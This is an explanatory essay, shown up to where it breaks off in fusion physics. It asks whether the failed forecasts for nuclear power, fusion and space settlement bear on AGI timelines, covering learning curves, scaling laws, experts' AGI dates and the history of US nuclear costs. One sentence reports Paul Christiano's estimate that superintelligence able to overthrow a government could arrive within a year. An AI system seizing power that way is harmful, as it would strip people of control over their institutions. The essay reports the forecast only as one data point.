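# Do the failed forecasts for nuclear power, fusion and space settlement apply to AI?

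## What is being compared?

After the Second World War, engineers and governments often predicted confidently that nuclear power, fusion power and space settlement would transform the world within a few decades. Many of these predictions included dates, and all three technologies fell far short of the forecasts. Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat released when heavy atoms split. Fusion stations would use the heat released when light atoms join, the process that powers the Sun. Space settlement means people living permanently in orbit or on the Moon or Mars.

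Artificial intelligence (AI) now attracts forecasts at least as bold. Many are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the full range of mental work people do. Several leading figures in the field expect AGI before 2030. Sceptics reply that clever people have made this sort of promise before. The strength of this objection depends on what went wrong in the earlier cases and whether the AI forecasts could go wrong in the same way.

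### The sceptic's argument

A simple version of the argument puts AGI, fusion, space colonies and nanotechnology (here, tiny machines that build things atom by atom) in a single class of "cornucopian predictions", forecasts that a technology will bring abundance. Fusion always seems to be 30 to 50 years away. Forecasts of space colonies tend to put them either 20 to 25 years or centuries away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of AI's arrival and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. On this argument, people should treat a new date for AGI like a new date for fusion.

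This argument has some merit. If forecasters keep predicting that a goal is the same number of years away, they probably have no good way of measuring how far off it is.

But the class also includes successes such as mass production, electricity, artificial fertiliser and recorded music, which all delivered something close to abundance by earlier standards. A sceptic can fairly ask whether mainstream forecasters predicted these decades ahead, because a technology that nobody predicted is not a successful forecast. One reply is that popular magazines did predict them, by extending the trends of a period when living standards were rising fast. This argument is unlikely to settle much, because "cornucopian" only describes how good the outcome would be. It leaves out why anyone expected the outcome and what could prevent it, which we need to know before treating a failure in one field as evidence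 about another.

### Four kinds of claim

A forecast about a technology usually combines several claims that can each be right or wrong separately. A capability claim is a forecast of what the technology will be able to do, regardless of its cost or who uses it. A cost claim is a forecast of the price per unit of output, such as a kilowatt-hour or a kilogram lifted into orbit. An adoption claim is a forecast of how widely people will build, buy or use the technology. A date claim specifies a year for any of these.

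Each field has a case where the claims came apart:

- Nuclear reactors have supplied electricity since the 1950s, yet American utilities built only a fraction of the reactors that planners had forecast.
- In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, decades after the first target dates and still a long way from a power station.
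- Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody stayed.
- AI won a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as forecast, while radiologists outlasted a prediction that they would be obsolete by 2021.

The AI verdicts come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts and marked only the olympiad one as a hit. That hit rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the site picks the most prominent predictions and five is a very small sample. The misses include forecasts that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce, both with 2025 deadlines. Such a miss shows that the predicted date was wrong, but not whether the same thing happened a year later.

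AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between capability and adoption. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. They also report that the framing of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, so some of the 69-year gap may not reflect considered views about deployment. The survey is also old by the standards of this field, and its median dates had already moved since the previous survey, by 13 years for capability and 48 for automation. Even so, someone who doubts that all labour will be automated may not disagree with someone who expects very capable machines.

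Some forecasts are also conditional, meaning they hold only if someone supplies a stated input, such as a budget. Suppose a physicist promises a working reactor in twenty years, given a certain level of funding. If the funding never comes, the physicist has not been proved wrong, though listeners tend to remember only the twenty years.

### When one failure is evidence about another forecast

Two forecasts share structure when they make the same kind of claim, depend on the same kind of condition and can fail for the same reason. For example, a forecast from the 1960s that nuclear electricity would get cheaper as utilities gained experience building reactors shares structure with a forecast that AI services will get cheaper as companies gain experience running data centres. Both predict falling costs, both depend on continued building, and rising construction costs could make either one wrong.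 The nuclear record is therefore relevant to the AI forecast, though it may not be decisive. It has much less bearing on whether an AI system will be able to prove a given theorem.

Four mechanisms are the main suspects in the older failures, and each could in principle act on AI:

- Cost curves: builders expect each unit to get cheaper with experience, and instead the cost levels off or rises.
- Physical limits: nature makes the task harder than the forecast assumed, or some input, such as energy or materials, runs short.
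- Regulation: governments, courts or local opponents forbid a project, delay it or make it more expensive.
- Demand: the technology works, but too few customers want it at the price on offer.

Regulation, cost and lack of demand are hard to separate in practice as causes of failure. When a safety rule changes halfway through construction, the plant costs more, and the higher cost puts off buyers. Historians can then disagree about which of the three ended the project.

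### The learning rate

Cost claims often rest on a regularity that economists have found in many manufactured goods, where unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That percentage is the learning rate. If cost varies as cumulative output to the power −b, then doubling output multiplies cost by 2^(−b), and the learning rate is

LR = 100(1 − 2^(−b)).

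If b is 0.322, then 2^(−0.322) is about 0.80, so the learning rate is 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. The learning rate can also be negative. If b is −0.2, each doubling raises the cost by about 15%, and the eighth unit costs about $152.

The formula predicts cost from cumulative output, so when cost reaches a given level depends on how fast output grows. At a learning rate of 20%, a tenfold fall in cost requires a little over ten doublings. That takes about a decade if cumulative output doubles every year, but about a century if it doubles every ten years. A forecaster can therefore be right about the learning rate and badly wrong about the date if orders fall sharply. The curve is also only a fit to past data. Costs may have fallen for reasons other than experience, such as cheaper materials, and those may not last.

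### Scaling laws

AI forecasters rely on a similarly shaped curve that relates different quantities. Developers train a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, largely by having it predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size and to the computing power and data used to train it. Each time developers multiply those inputs by a given factor, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by roughly a fixed percentage. Before anyone pays to train a large model, researchers can fit the curve to much smaller, cheaper ones and estimate how well the large one will predict.

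Forecasters have understandable reasons to extrapolate from this. Sarma and colleagues, who are sceptical of much AI forecasting, still find real predictive signal in three of its inputs: trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware; investment by people with their own money at stake; and scaling laws, which have held with some regularity. Together these give forecasters a chain of reasoning that had no close equivalent for a Moon colony: spending buys chips, chips supply computing power, and computing power lowers models' prediction error.

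The last link, from prediction error to useful abilities, is the weakest. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress towards AGI is hard to measure because AGI is about generality, and it is much easier to build a test for one specific thing. Forecasts of abilities can also be too low, which sceptics do not expect. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028: training on text, training by trial and reward, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and giving them software to act as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he found that all four had kept working so far, but that his expectations for AI's abilities by the end of 2026 had been too modest. Todd was assessing his own forecast, but his example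 shows that someone can predict the trend in the inputs correctly and still misjudge the abilities they will produce.

A scaling law also supports only a conditional forecast, that error will fall if somebody supplies the computing power. Because each further step takes a multiple of the previous inputs, the law can hold while every improvement costs more than the last. A claim about capability could therefore come true even if a claim about cost failed.

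### What forecasters now claim about AI

People disagree about what "AGI" means, and by one account it has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded from these remarks that it had become a marketing term. A claim this vague cannot be proved wrong, so it is of little use as a test.

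Legg's definition is more specific. He uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human thought, including devising new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his proposed test. A system would have to pass all the typical tasks, and then teams with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%.

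Demis Hassabis, who runs what is now Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* also describes an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This standard is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. Legg earlier expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so unless he now expects a shorter gap, Hassabis is more optimistic than he is.

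Hassabis's date for AGI is also getting closer, unlike the dates forecast for fusion. His forecast has shortened from three to five years to two to three years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026). The longer forecast, as of June 2026, put AGI somewhere between 2029 and 2031. Kanchwala cautions that news outlets disagree about the earlier figures. A shorter forecast shows only that the forecaster has become more confident, but it does differ from the sceptic's picture of a goal that stays the same distance away.

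Other forecasts go beyond AGI to superintelligence, AI that is more capable than any human expert. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. His forecast is conditional on nobody slowing development down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a cautious forecast the same month. His median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance to an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the same chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about a feedback loop. If AI systems can do AI research, they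 may find ways to get more out of the same chips, and the resulting better systems may then find further improvements. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that the loop would bring large improvements quickly without more chips.

That loop matters for the comparison because reactors and rockets do not design their successors. To the extent that a short forecast depends on the loop, the record of nuclear power or fusion provides little evidence about whether the loop will work. It may provide more evidence about the chips, power stations and paying customers that AI companies need in the meantime. Erdil is not a sceptic in the usual sense, and expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control a robot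 to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

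## Why did nuclear power fall so far short of its forecasts?

Of the three older technologies, nuclear power came closest to success. Reactors work, and in 2025 they generated more electricity than in any earlier year. Forecasters were right that the technology would work, but wrong about how cheap the electricity would be and how many reactors people would build. Three common explanations are that demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners expected, reactors became more expensive instead of cheaper, and safety regulation tightened. All three happened, but they explain quite different amounts of the shortfall.

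### "Too cheap to meter"

The most famous forecast for nuclear power was unofficial. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines and a much longer human lifespan.

Defenders of the industry have long argued that Strauss meant fusion, which his agency was then researching in secret. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds little evidence for this. Staff suggestions for the speech dealt with the reactor programme, and the speech itself dealt with fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors. He repeated the prediction and said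 he hoped to live to see it come true. When he did discuss fusion in public, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

So Strauss probably meant ordinary nuclear power, but he had told the audience that he was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry disowned the remark. The president of one Ohio utility called it a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel had been free, customers would still have paid for the power station, the wires and the staff. Sceptics who quote Strauss against AI forecasts are therefore quoting a personal aside that informed people rejected at the time. The planners' forecasts of the 1970s are a much better test, because experts made them carefully and governments and companies relied on them.

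### The capacity forecasts

In 1975 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, published an article by Goodman and Krymm, *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. The article's reference case was 3,600 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, where one gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. The world had about 350 GW in 2000, a tenth of the forecast.

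The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* (1974) forecast that the United States would have 850 to 1,400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences puts the actual figure at 98 GW, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 9 to 14. The academy also cites a Department of Energy forecast of 1,200 GW, with almost 700 GW of it to be added in the 1990s, but American capacity fell slightly in that decade.

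These forecasts were more reasonable than they now look. World capacity grew from 7 GW in 1965 to about 92 GW in 1975, or roughly 29% a year. Reaching 3,600 GW by 2000 required growth of only about 16% a year, so the reference case already included a considerable slowdown.

Nuclear power also seemed economical. The price of oil had just quadrupled, and Goodman and Krymm calculated that a nuclear station's fuel savings would repay its extra construction cost within three or four years. They thought that, on cost alone, almost every new station built to run around the clock from 1980 ought to be nuclear.

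They also named financing, licensing, public attitudes and government commitment as constraints, and admitted that several of these "cannot at present be quantified". They showed that earlier forecasts had been unstable. Between 1962 and 1970 the forecast of American nuclear capacity in 1980 nearly quadrupled, and by 1974 it had fallen by about 30%. They still published a forecast of 3,600 GW, and concluded that nuclear stations would probably supply more than half of the world's electricity by 2000, "regardless of temporary delays and possible setbacks".

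They also published a hypothetical maximum of 5,300 GW, which assumed that all the constraints specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. The reference case is about a third below that maximum, which gives a rough measure of how much weight they gave to the obstacles. The outcome was 93% below it. Listing the right risks did very little for the accuracy of the forecast, because nobody knew how large an allowance to make for them. Many AI forecasts come with a similar list of caveats, and a reader should ask whether the caveats have changed the number.

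A shortage of uranium did not hold nuclear power back, and physical limits had little to do with the failure. Goodman and Krymm judged that uranium would not run short, provided mining companies kept exploring. The world had only a tenth of the expected reactors, so it never tested that judgement at full scale.

### How much did slower demand matter?

American electricity load grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double every ten years, but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. These figures come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. In the early 1970s, most utilities forecast demand by extending the trend line, without accounting for economic growth or customers' response to prices.

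The Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised the cost of fuel, and the economy slowed. The average price of electricity, which had fallen for twenty years, rose by about 4% a year after inflation from 1970 to 1982. A later study for the industry, *NERC summary load forecasts*, blamed the forecast errors on the unexpected economic slowdown and on either the persistence of higher prices or forecasters' failure to see how strongly customers would react to them.

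Utilities took a long time to accept the change. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) examined the projections that the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) had published every year since 1974. The projections had been too high, and the council lowered the growth rate each year, so the successive forecasts form a fan when drawn on one chart. Until 1972 utilities expected peak load to grow by about 7% a year or more, according to regional figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). By 1982 they expected between 1.8% and 4.2%, depending on the region.

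We can estimate how much of the nuclear shortfall this explains. The Energy Information Administration's *Electricity End Use, 1949-2011* records sales of 1,713 billion kilowatt-hours in 1973 and 3,421 billion in 2000. That is a 2.0-fold rise, or 2.6% a year, so the slower growth of the first decade turned out to be the long-run rate as well. If sales had kept growing at 7.1%, they would have risen by a factor of 1.071^27, which is about 6.4. Demand in 2000 was therefore lower than the old trend implied by a factor of

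6.4 / 2.0 ≈ 3.2.

Nuclear power in the United States fell short of its forecasts by a factor of 9 to 14. If it had kept its forecast share of a smaller market, slower growth in demand would explain a factor of 3.2, leaving a factor of roughly 3 to 4.5 to other causes. Because these factors multiply, demand explains around half of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

The 3.2 figure may be too low or too high. It may be too low because utilities build new stations mainly to meet growth, and nearly all the forecast reactors were new. A 6.4-fold rise in demand requires new supply of 5.4 times the 1973 level, whereas a 2.0-fold rise requires only 1.0 times that level. On this reckoning, the market for new stations shrank by a factor of 5.4, not counting replacements for old ones.

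It may be too high because some forecasters had already stopped expecting 7.1%. In *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, Lane (1977) expected utilities to deliver 5,743 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, only 1.7 times the actual amount. Lane still expected reactors to generate two-thirds of all electricity, which implies about 690 GW of nuclear capacity, seven times the actual figure.

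| How the estimate treats demand | Total shortfall | Part due to demand | Part left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear keeps its forecast share of all electricity | 9 to 14 | 3.2 | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| Nuclear supplies only the growth in demand | 9 to 14 | 5.4 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Lane's lower demand forecast | 7 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Another calculation shows how much demand mattered. With Lane's assumptions about transmission losses and how much of the time reactors would run, supplying every kilowatt-hour that Americans bought in 2000 would have taken roughly 610 GW of reactors. The AEC's lowest estimate was 850 GW. Even if reactors had been cheap, popular and lightly regulated, that forecast would very probably have failed.

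The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compared several models from the early 1970s of total American energy use and found that nearly all of them greatly overestimated demand in 2000. The nuclear forecasters made the same mistake, so part of their failure was a failure of energy forecasting in general, and we would learn little about reactors from that part.

### Why utilities cancelled their reactors

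By the end of 1982 American utilities had cancelled 100 reactors with a combined capacity of 110 GW, 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. They had spent about $10 billion on them. They cancelled only 39 units that would have burned fossil fuels. The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons from the utilities themselves and from the rulings of state commissions, and most cancellations had more than one:

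- Lower forecasts of demand: 52 units
- Difficulty in raising money: 44 units
- Changing or uncertain regulation: 38 units
- Loss of the cost advantage over other power stations: 18 units

The agency warned that these counts are a poor guide to how much each reason mattered. Utility managers also had an incentive to blame their own misjudgements on customers, lenders or regulators.

A utility that burned a lot of oil or gas could often have saved money by finishing a reactor and shutting older stations, even if its customers needed no extra electricity. But many utilities could not afford to wait for those savings, and cancelling a reactor was a quick way to stop spending when growth in demand slowed. State commissions generally let utilities recover the cost of a station only once it was generating, and a reactor could take a decade to license and build. Privately owned utilities raised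 30% of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53% by 1980, at much higher interest rates. OTA noted that almost 80% of utilities had one of the top two credit ratings at the start of the 1970s, and fewer than a quarter did by the early 1980s.

Cancellations explain only part of the gap. Utilities ordered about 246 GW of nuclear capacity in total, and if they had completed every reactor, the United States would still have had less than a third of the AEC's low estimate. The forecast depended on hundreds of further orders, but utilities placed none after 1978. By 1984, in OTA's judgement, no American utility would seriously consider nuclear power.

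### Why American reactors became more expensive

If demand explains about half of the American shortfall, the rising cost of reactors probably explains much of the rest. In real terms, reactors due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971. The cost of coal-fired stations rose only about threefold, and they took much less time to build.

The most detailed study of the causes is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020). They began with the construction costs of 107 American plants, excluding interest, and estimated a learning rate of −115%, which means that the cost of a plant rose to 2.15 times its previous level each time the country's cumulative nuclear capacity doubled. Official guidelines and academic studies had typically assumed that costs would fall by 1% to 10% per doubling.

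Companies kept changing their designs, so an average of this kind could hide a fall in costs as each design was repeated. Eash-Gates and colleagues therefore looked separately at the four standard designs that passed 8 GW of installed capacity. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

Wages, safety rules and reactor size changed over the same years, so the −115% figure does not mean that experience made builders worse. To find out why costs rose, the researchers split the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 components and compared their costs in 1976 and 1987.

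Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering work at head office, supervision on site, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The reactor itself had hardly changed, but the construction around it took more paid work to design, manage, check and redo.

They then studied the containment building in more depth. This is the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. In the first decade the design stayed the same, but workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. A survey of workers at the time found that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for materials or tools, working in overcrowded areas or getting in the way of other crews. After 1987 a new design caused most of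 the increase. It cooled the reactor without pumps or operators in an emergency, but it needed a steel shell five times as thick.

All of this happened on building sites, where each project has its own ground, weather, contractors and schedule. Factories that make thousands of identical solar panels have a very different record. A forecaster who wants to know whether a technology will get cheaper should probably ask first whether it is more like a construction project or a factory product.

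### France, Japan and South Korea

The American record might only show that America built reactors badly, since dozens of utilities ordered customised plants from several manufacturers. In France, a single state utility, EDF, built 58 reactors to a few standard designs under stable safety rules. If experience makes reactors cheaper anywhere, it should have done so there.

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that real construction costs rose substantially even in the French programme, which he regarded as arguably the most successful in any industrialised country. He called this a case of "negative learning", in which costs rise as experience accumulates.

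Grubler had to estimate the costs from EDF's annual investment reports. In 2012 the French national audit office published the actual figures, and *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used them to repeat the analysis. Grubler's estimates were accurate for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. Costs had risen by 3.76% a year, compared with 8.97% on Grubler's figures. At the lower rate costs double in about 19 years, and at the higher rate in about eight.

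Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell as EDF repeated the same type of reactor. General experience building reactors did not lower costs, and neither did building larger ones. EDF kept moving to bigger and more complex types, and each move raised costs by more than repetition had saved. The finding about repetition is fairly fragile. Size, experience and construction time all rose together in France, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects and produced no significant results. The researchers had to use a statistical method that combines overlapping variables into a few composite ones, and their data covered fewer than 60 reactors. The lower rate of cost increase is more secure, because it comes directly from the audited accounts.

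Reactor construction costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus assembled costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide, and their summary in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes the United States as an outlier. South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors that already worked, and one company designs, builds and owns all its plants. Other research has found roughly stable costs in Japan between 1980 and 2011.

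The institute campaigns for nuclear power, and Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independently verified cost figures for China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. The Korean figures may therefore make the industry look better than it is, but they would have to be very wrong for South Korea's record to match that of the United States. The international record seems to rule out the sceptics' strongest claim, that reactors inevitably become more expensive as people build more of them. It also gives little support to the optimists, because costs fell continuously in only one of the seven countries.

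### How much was regulation to blame?

Supporters of nuclear power often blame regulators for its failure, and there is good evidence that regulation raised American costs. An official account of rising indirect costs, published in 1988, put the spread of safety rules, codes and standards first among the causes. Builders had to redo finished work when requirements changed, and managers spent their time preparing for inspections. In the 1970s the rules began to specify how crews should pour concrete and test reinforcing bars, and federal inspectors took up permanent posts on site. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the regulator stopped issuing operating licences for ten months.

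Statistical studies also link stricter regulation to higher costs, although several of the older ones are weak. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque explain in their review that those studies used the passage of time as a measure of how strict regulation was, so anything else that raised costs over the period would have looked like an effect of regulation. In a 2012 study, Mark Cooper used more direct measures, the number of safety rules and the fines that the regulator imposed, and found that these were the most consistent predictors of rising costs. There is similar evidence from France, where reactors with better safety records cost more to build.

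Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the rise in the cost of containment buildings to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work. This estimate counts only direct interference, and the containment building accounted for only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in the years for which they had full data. People sometimes mistakenly quote the 30% as regulation's share of the whole increase in reactor costs. Another 30% of the rise in containment costs came from research and design changes, some of them made for safety, and the remainder came from falling productivity, which regulation may have worsened indirectly. Regulation's true share for the containment building could therefore be well above 30%, and nobody has measured its share for a whole plant.

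The evidence against blaming regulators comes mainly from France and from the timing of US cancellations and deferrals. French costs rose under stable rules, although EDF did voluntarily add safety features to new reactors. In the United States, utilities had cancelled 52 of the 100 reactors before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, from the American Nuclear Society, cites the AEC's own report that utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because of worsening finances and lower demand forecasts. No utility told the Energy Information Administration that regulation was its only reason for cancelling. Costs and construction times also varied widely under the same federal rules. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which was competitive,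 while other reactors under construction at the time of the accident took far longer and cost far more.

Regulation was also partly a response to problems with the technology itself. The Energy Information Administration observed that operating reactors had revealed many unforeseen safety problems that needed correcting. Some of the new rules were wasteful, and the constant changes certainly were. But some of the added cost came from learning what a safe reactor required, and the forecasters of the 1960s had left that cost out because nobody yet knew those requirements.

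On balance, regulation was one of the main causes of the American cost increase, and perhaps the largest. It contributed less to the shortfall against the forecasts. Slower growth in demand would have made those forecasts too high by a factor of two or more under any rules, and costs would probably have risen somewhat even with a lenient regulator, as they did in France. Regulation and slow demand growth also reinforced each other. Delays added more to costs when interest rates were high, and a utility with slow-growing sales had less reason to put up with them.

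### Nuclear forecasts in 2026

At the end of 2025 the world had 413 operating reactors with a capacity of 377 GW, according to IAEA figures reported by Hunt (2026) in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*. That capacity is only slightly higher than in 2000. The reactors generated a record 2,702 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, but other sources grew faster, so nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 8.7% to 8.4%.

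Forecasters have nevertheless become more optimistic. In September 2026 the IAEA raised its projections for the sixth year in a row, to between 641 and 1,045 GW by 2050. In November the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 825 GW by 2050 under existing policies and 886 GW under announced policies, compared with 728 GW a year earlier. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) attributes the change largely to the war in the Middle East, which has again made imported oil and gas look unreliable. The IEA also mentions new demand from AI and data centres.

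The current situation resembles 1975 in some uncomfortable ways. An oil shock has again improved the case for reactors on paper, and rising forecasts did not guarantee success in the 1960s. Campbell (2026) reports in *Rapidly increasing global nuclear energy capacity would involve significant challenges* that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has warned that rapid growth would need far more trained workers, finance and suppliers. Goodman and Krymm's list of difficulties already included finance and suppliers.

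Today's outlook is different in some ways. Nearly 90 GW was under construction in mid-2026, the most for over 35 years. Projections are also far more modest. Even the IAEA's high case for 2050 is less than a third of what the agency once expected for 2000. Today's projections also state their conditions more clearly. The World Nuclear Association's *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals* gives 1,467 GW by 2050, but only if existing reactors run for up to 80 years, every planned and proposed reactor starts on time and governments meet all their national targets. In September about 550 GW of the capacity in those targets had no specific project behind it, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026). The association's figure may well be sound as a conditional forecast, but it depends on reactors that nobody has ordered yet.

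## Why has fusion power kept missing its dates?

Fission reactors worked, but the forecasts for them failed because of cost and demand. No fusion power station exists, so nobody knows what fusion electricity would cost or how many utilities would buy it. Fusion's forecasters mostly predicted when the technology would work, and for seventy years they have pushed that date back. Some people blame physics that turned out harder than expected, while others blame governments that never paid for the machines the forecasts assumed.

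### Seven decades of dates

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that people would harness fusion in about 20 years. John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's Harwell atomic laboratory, told reporters in Geneva that nobody could forecast it, according to the newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power*.

Less than three years later, Cockcroft made a forecast himself. Harwell had built ZETA, a doughnut-shaped machine that passed a huge electric current through deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In August 1957 it began giving off large numbers of neutrons, as fusion would. According to *Sixty years ago* (2018), a history from the international fusion project ITER, Cockcroft opened a press conference the following January with a cautious statement. But the 400 journalists wanted a clear answer, and he eventually said he was "90 percent certain" that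 the neutrons came from fusion. One newspaper announced "A Sun of our own!" Less than four months later the team withdrew the claim, because the neutrons had come from instabilities in the hot gas.

The retraction concerned ZETA's results, while Cockcroft's timetable was a separate and much more careful claim. Time quoted him as saying that practical power would take at least ten years and might take 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. The 50 years ended in 2008 without practical fusion power. Soon after Cockcroft's forecast, the minister R. A. Butler told Parliament that work "of uncertain duration" remained (Hansard, *Controlled thermonuclear reactions*).

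Later forecasts were also too optimistic. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* (2018) reprints the opening of a February 1968 article headed "Power within 30 years", in which a scientist said that full-scale development could begin within five years. Post's *Fusion* (1971) includes a chart that puts the first applications in the 1980s and has fusion's economic and environmental benefits "in full swing by 1990". Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) describes a 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration that could have put a demonstration plant on the grid by 2000. In 1990 a government panel chose 2025 as the date for the same goal.

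In 1979, Department of Energy officials made a more cautious forecast, the only one here that could still come true. They expected significant amounts of commercial fusion energy between 2025 and 2050, according to *Fusion* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Target | Years ahead | Age of fusion research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
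| 1955 | Bhabha | Fusion power by 1975 | 20 | 4 |
| 1958 | Cockcroft | Practical power after 1978 | 20 or more | 7 |
| 1968 | Scientist in Science News | Power by 1998 | 30 | 17 |
| 1971 | Post | Full swing by 1990 | 19 | 20 |
| 1976 | ERDA | Demonstration plant by 2000 | 24 | 25 |
| 1979 | Department of Energy | Significant commercial energy, 2025 to 2050 | 46 to 71 | 28 |
| 1990 | Government panel | Demonstration plant by 2025 | 35 | 39 |

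The last column counts the years from 1951, when the US government began funding the research. The plasma physicist Peter Turchi recalls in *Fusion power's future* (2022) that when the programmes were 10 years old the reactor was 10 years away, at 20 years it was 20 years away, and so on. In a rough comparison, this pattern fits the forecasts of 1971, 1976 and 1990 quite well and the others badly, though the forecasts do not all have the same target.

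A goal can be achievable even if its predicted date keeps slipping. Turchi points out that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines. Hundreds of spacecraft now use them.

### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

Atomic nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires a very high temperature. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and it needs more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. When a deuterium and a tritium nucleus fuse, they produce a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy released, and a neutron, which carries the rest. The neutron escapes because magnetic fields cannot hold a particle with no charge. The helium can stay behind and heat the fuel.

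In 1955 J. D. Lawson, who worked at Harwell, calculated when a plasma would give back more energy than it took. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, set out the reasoning, which in simplified form compares heating with loss. Let n be the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature and τ the energy confinement time, which is how long the plasma would take to lose its heat at the current rate of leakage. Collisions need two nuclei, so helium heats each cubic metre at a rate proportional to n²:

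heating = n²RE / 4,

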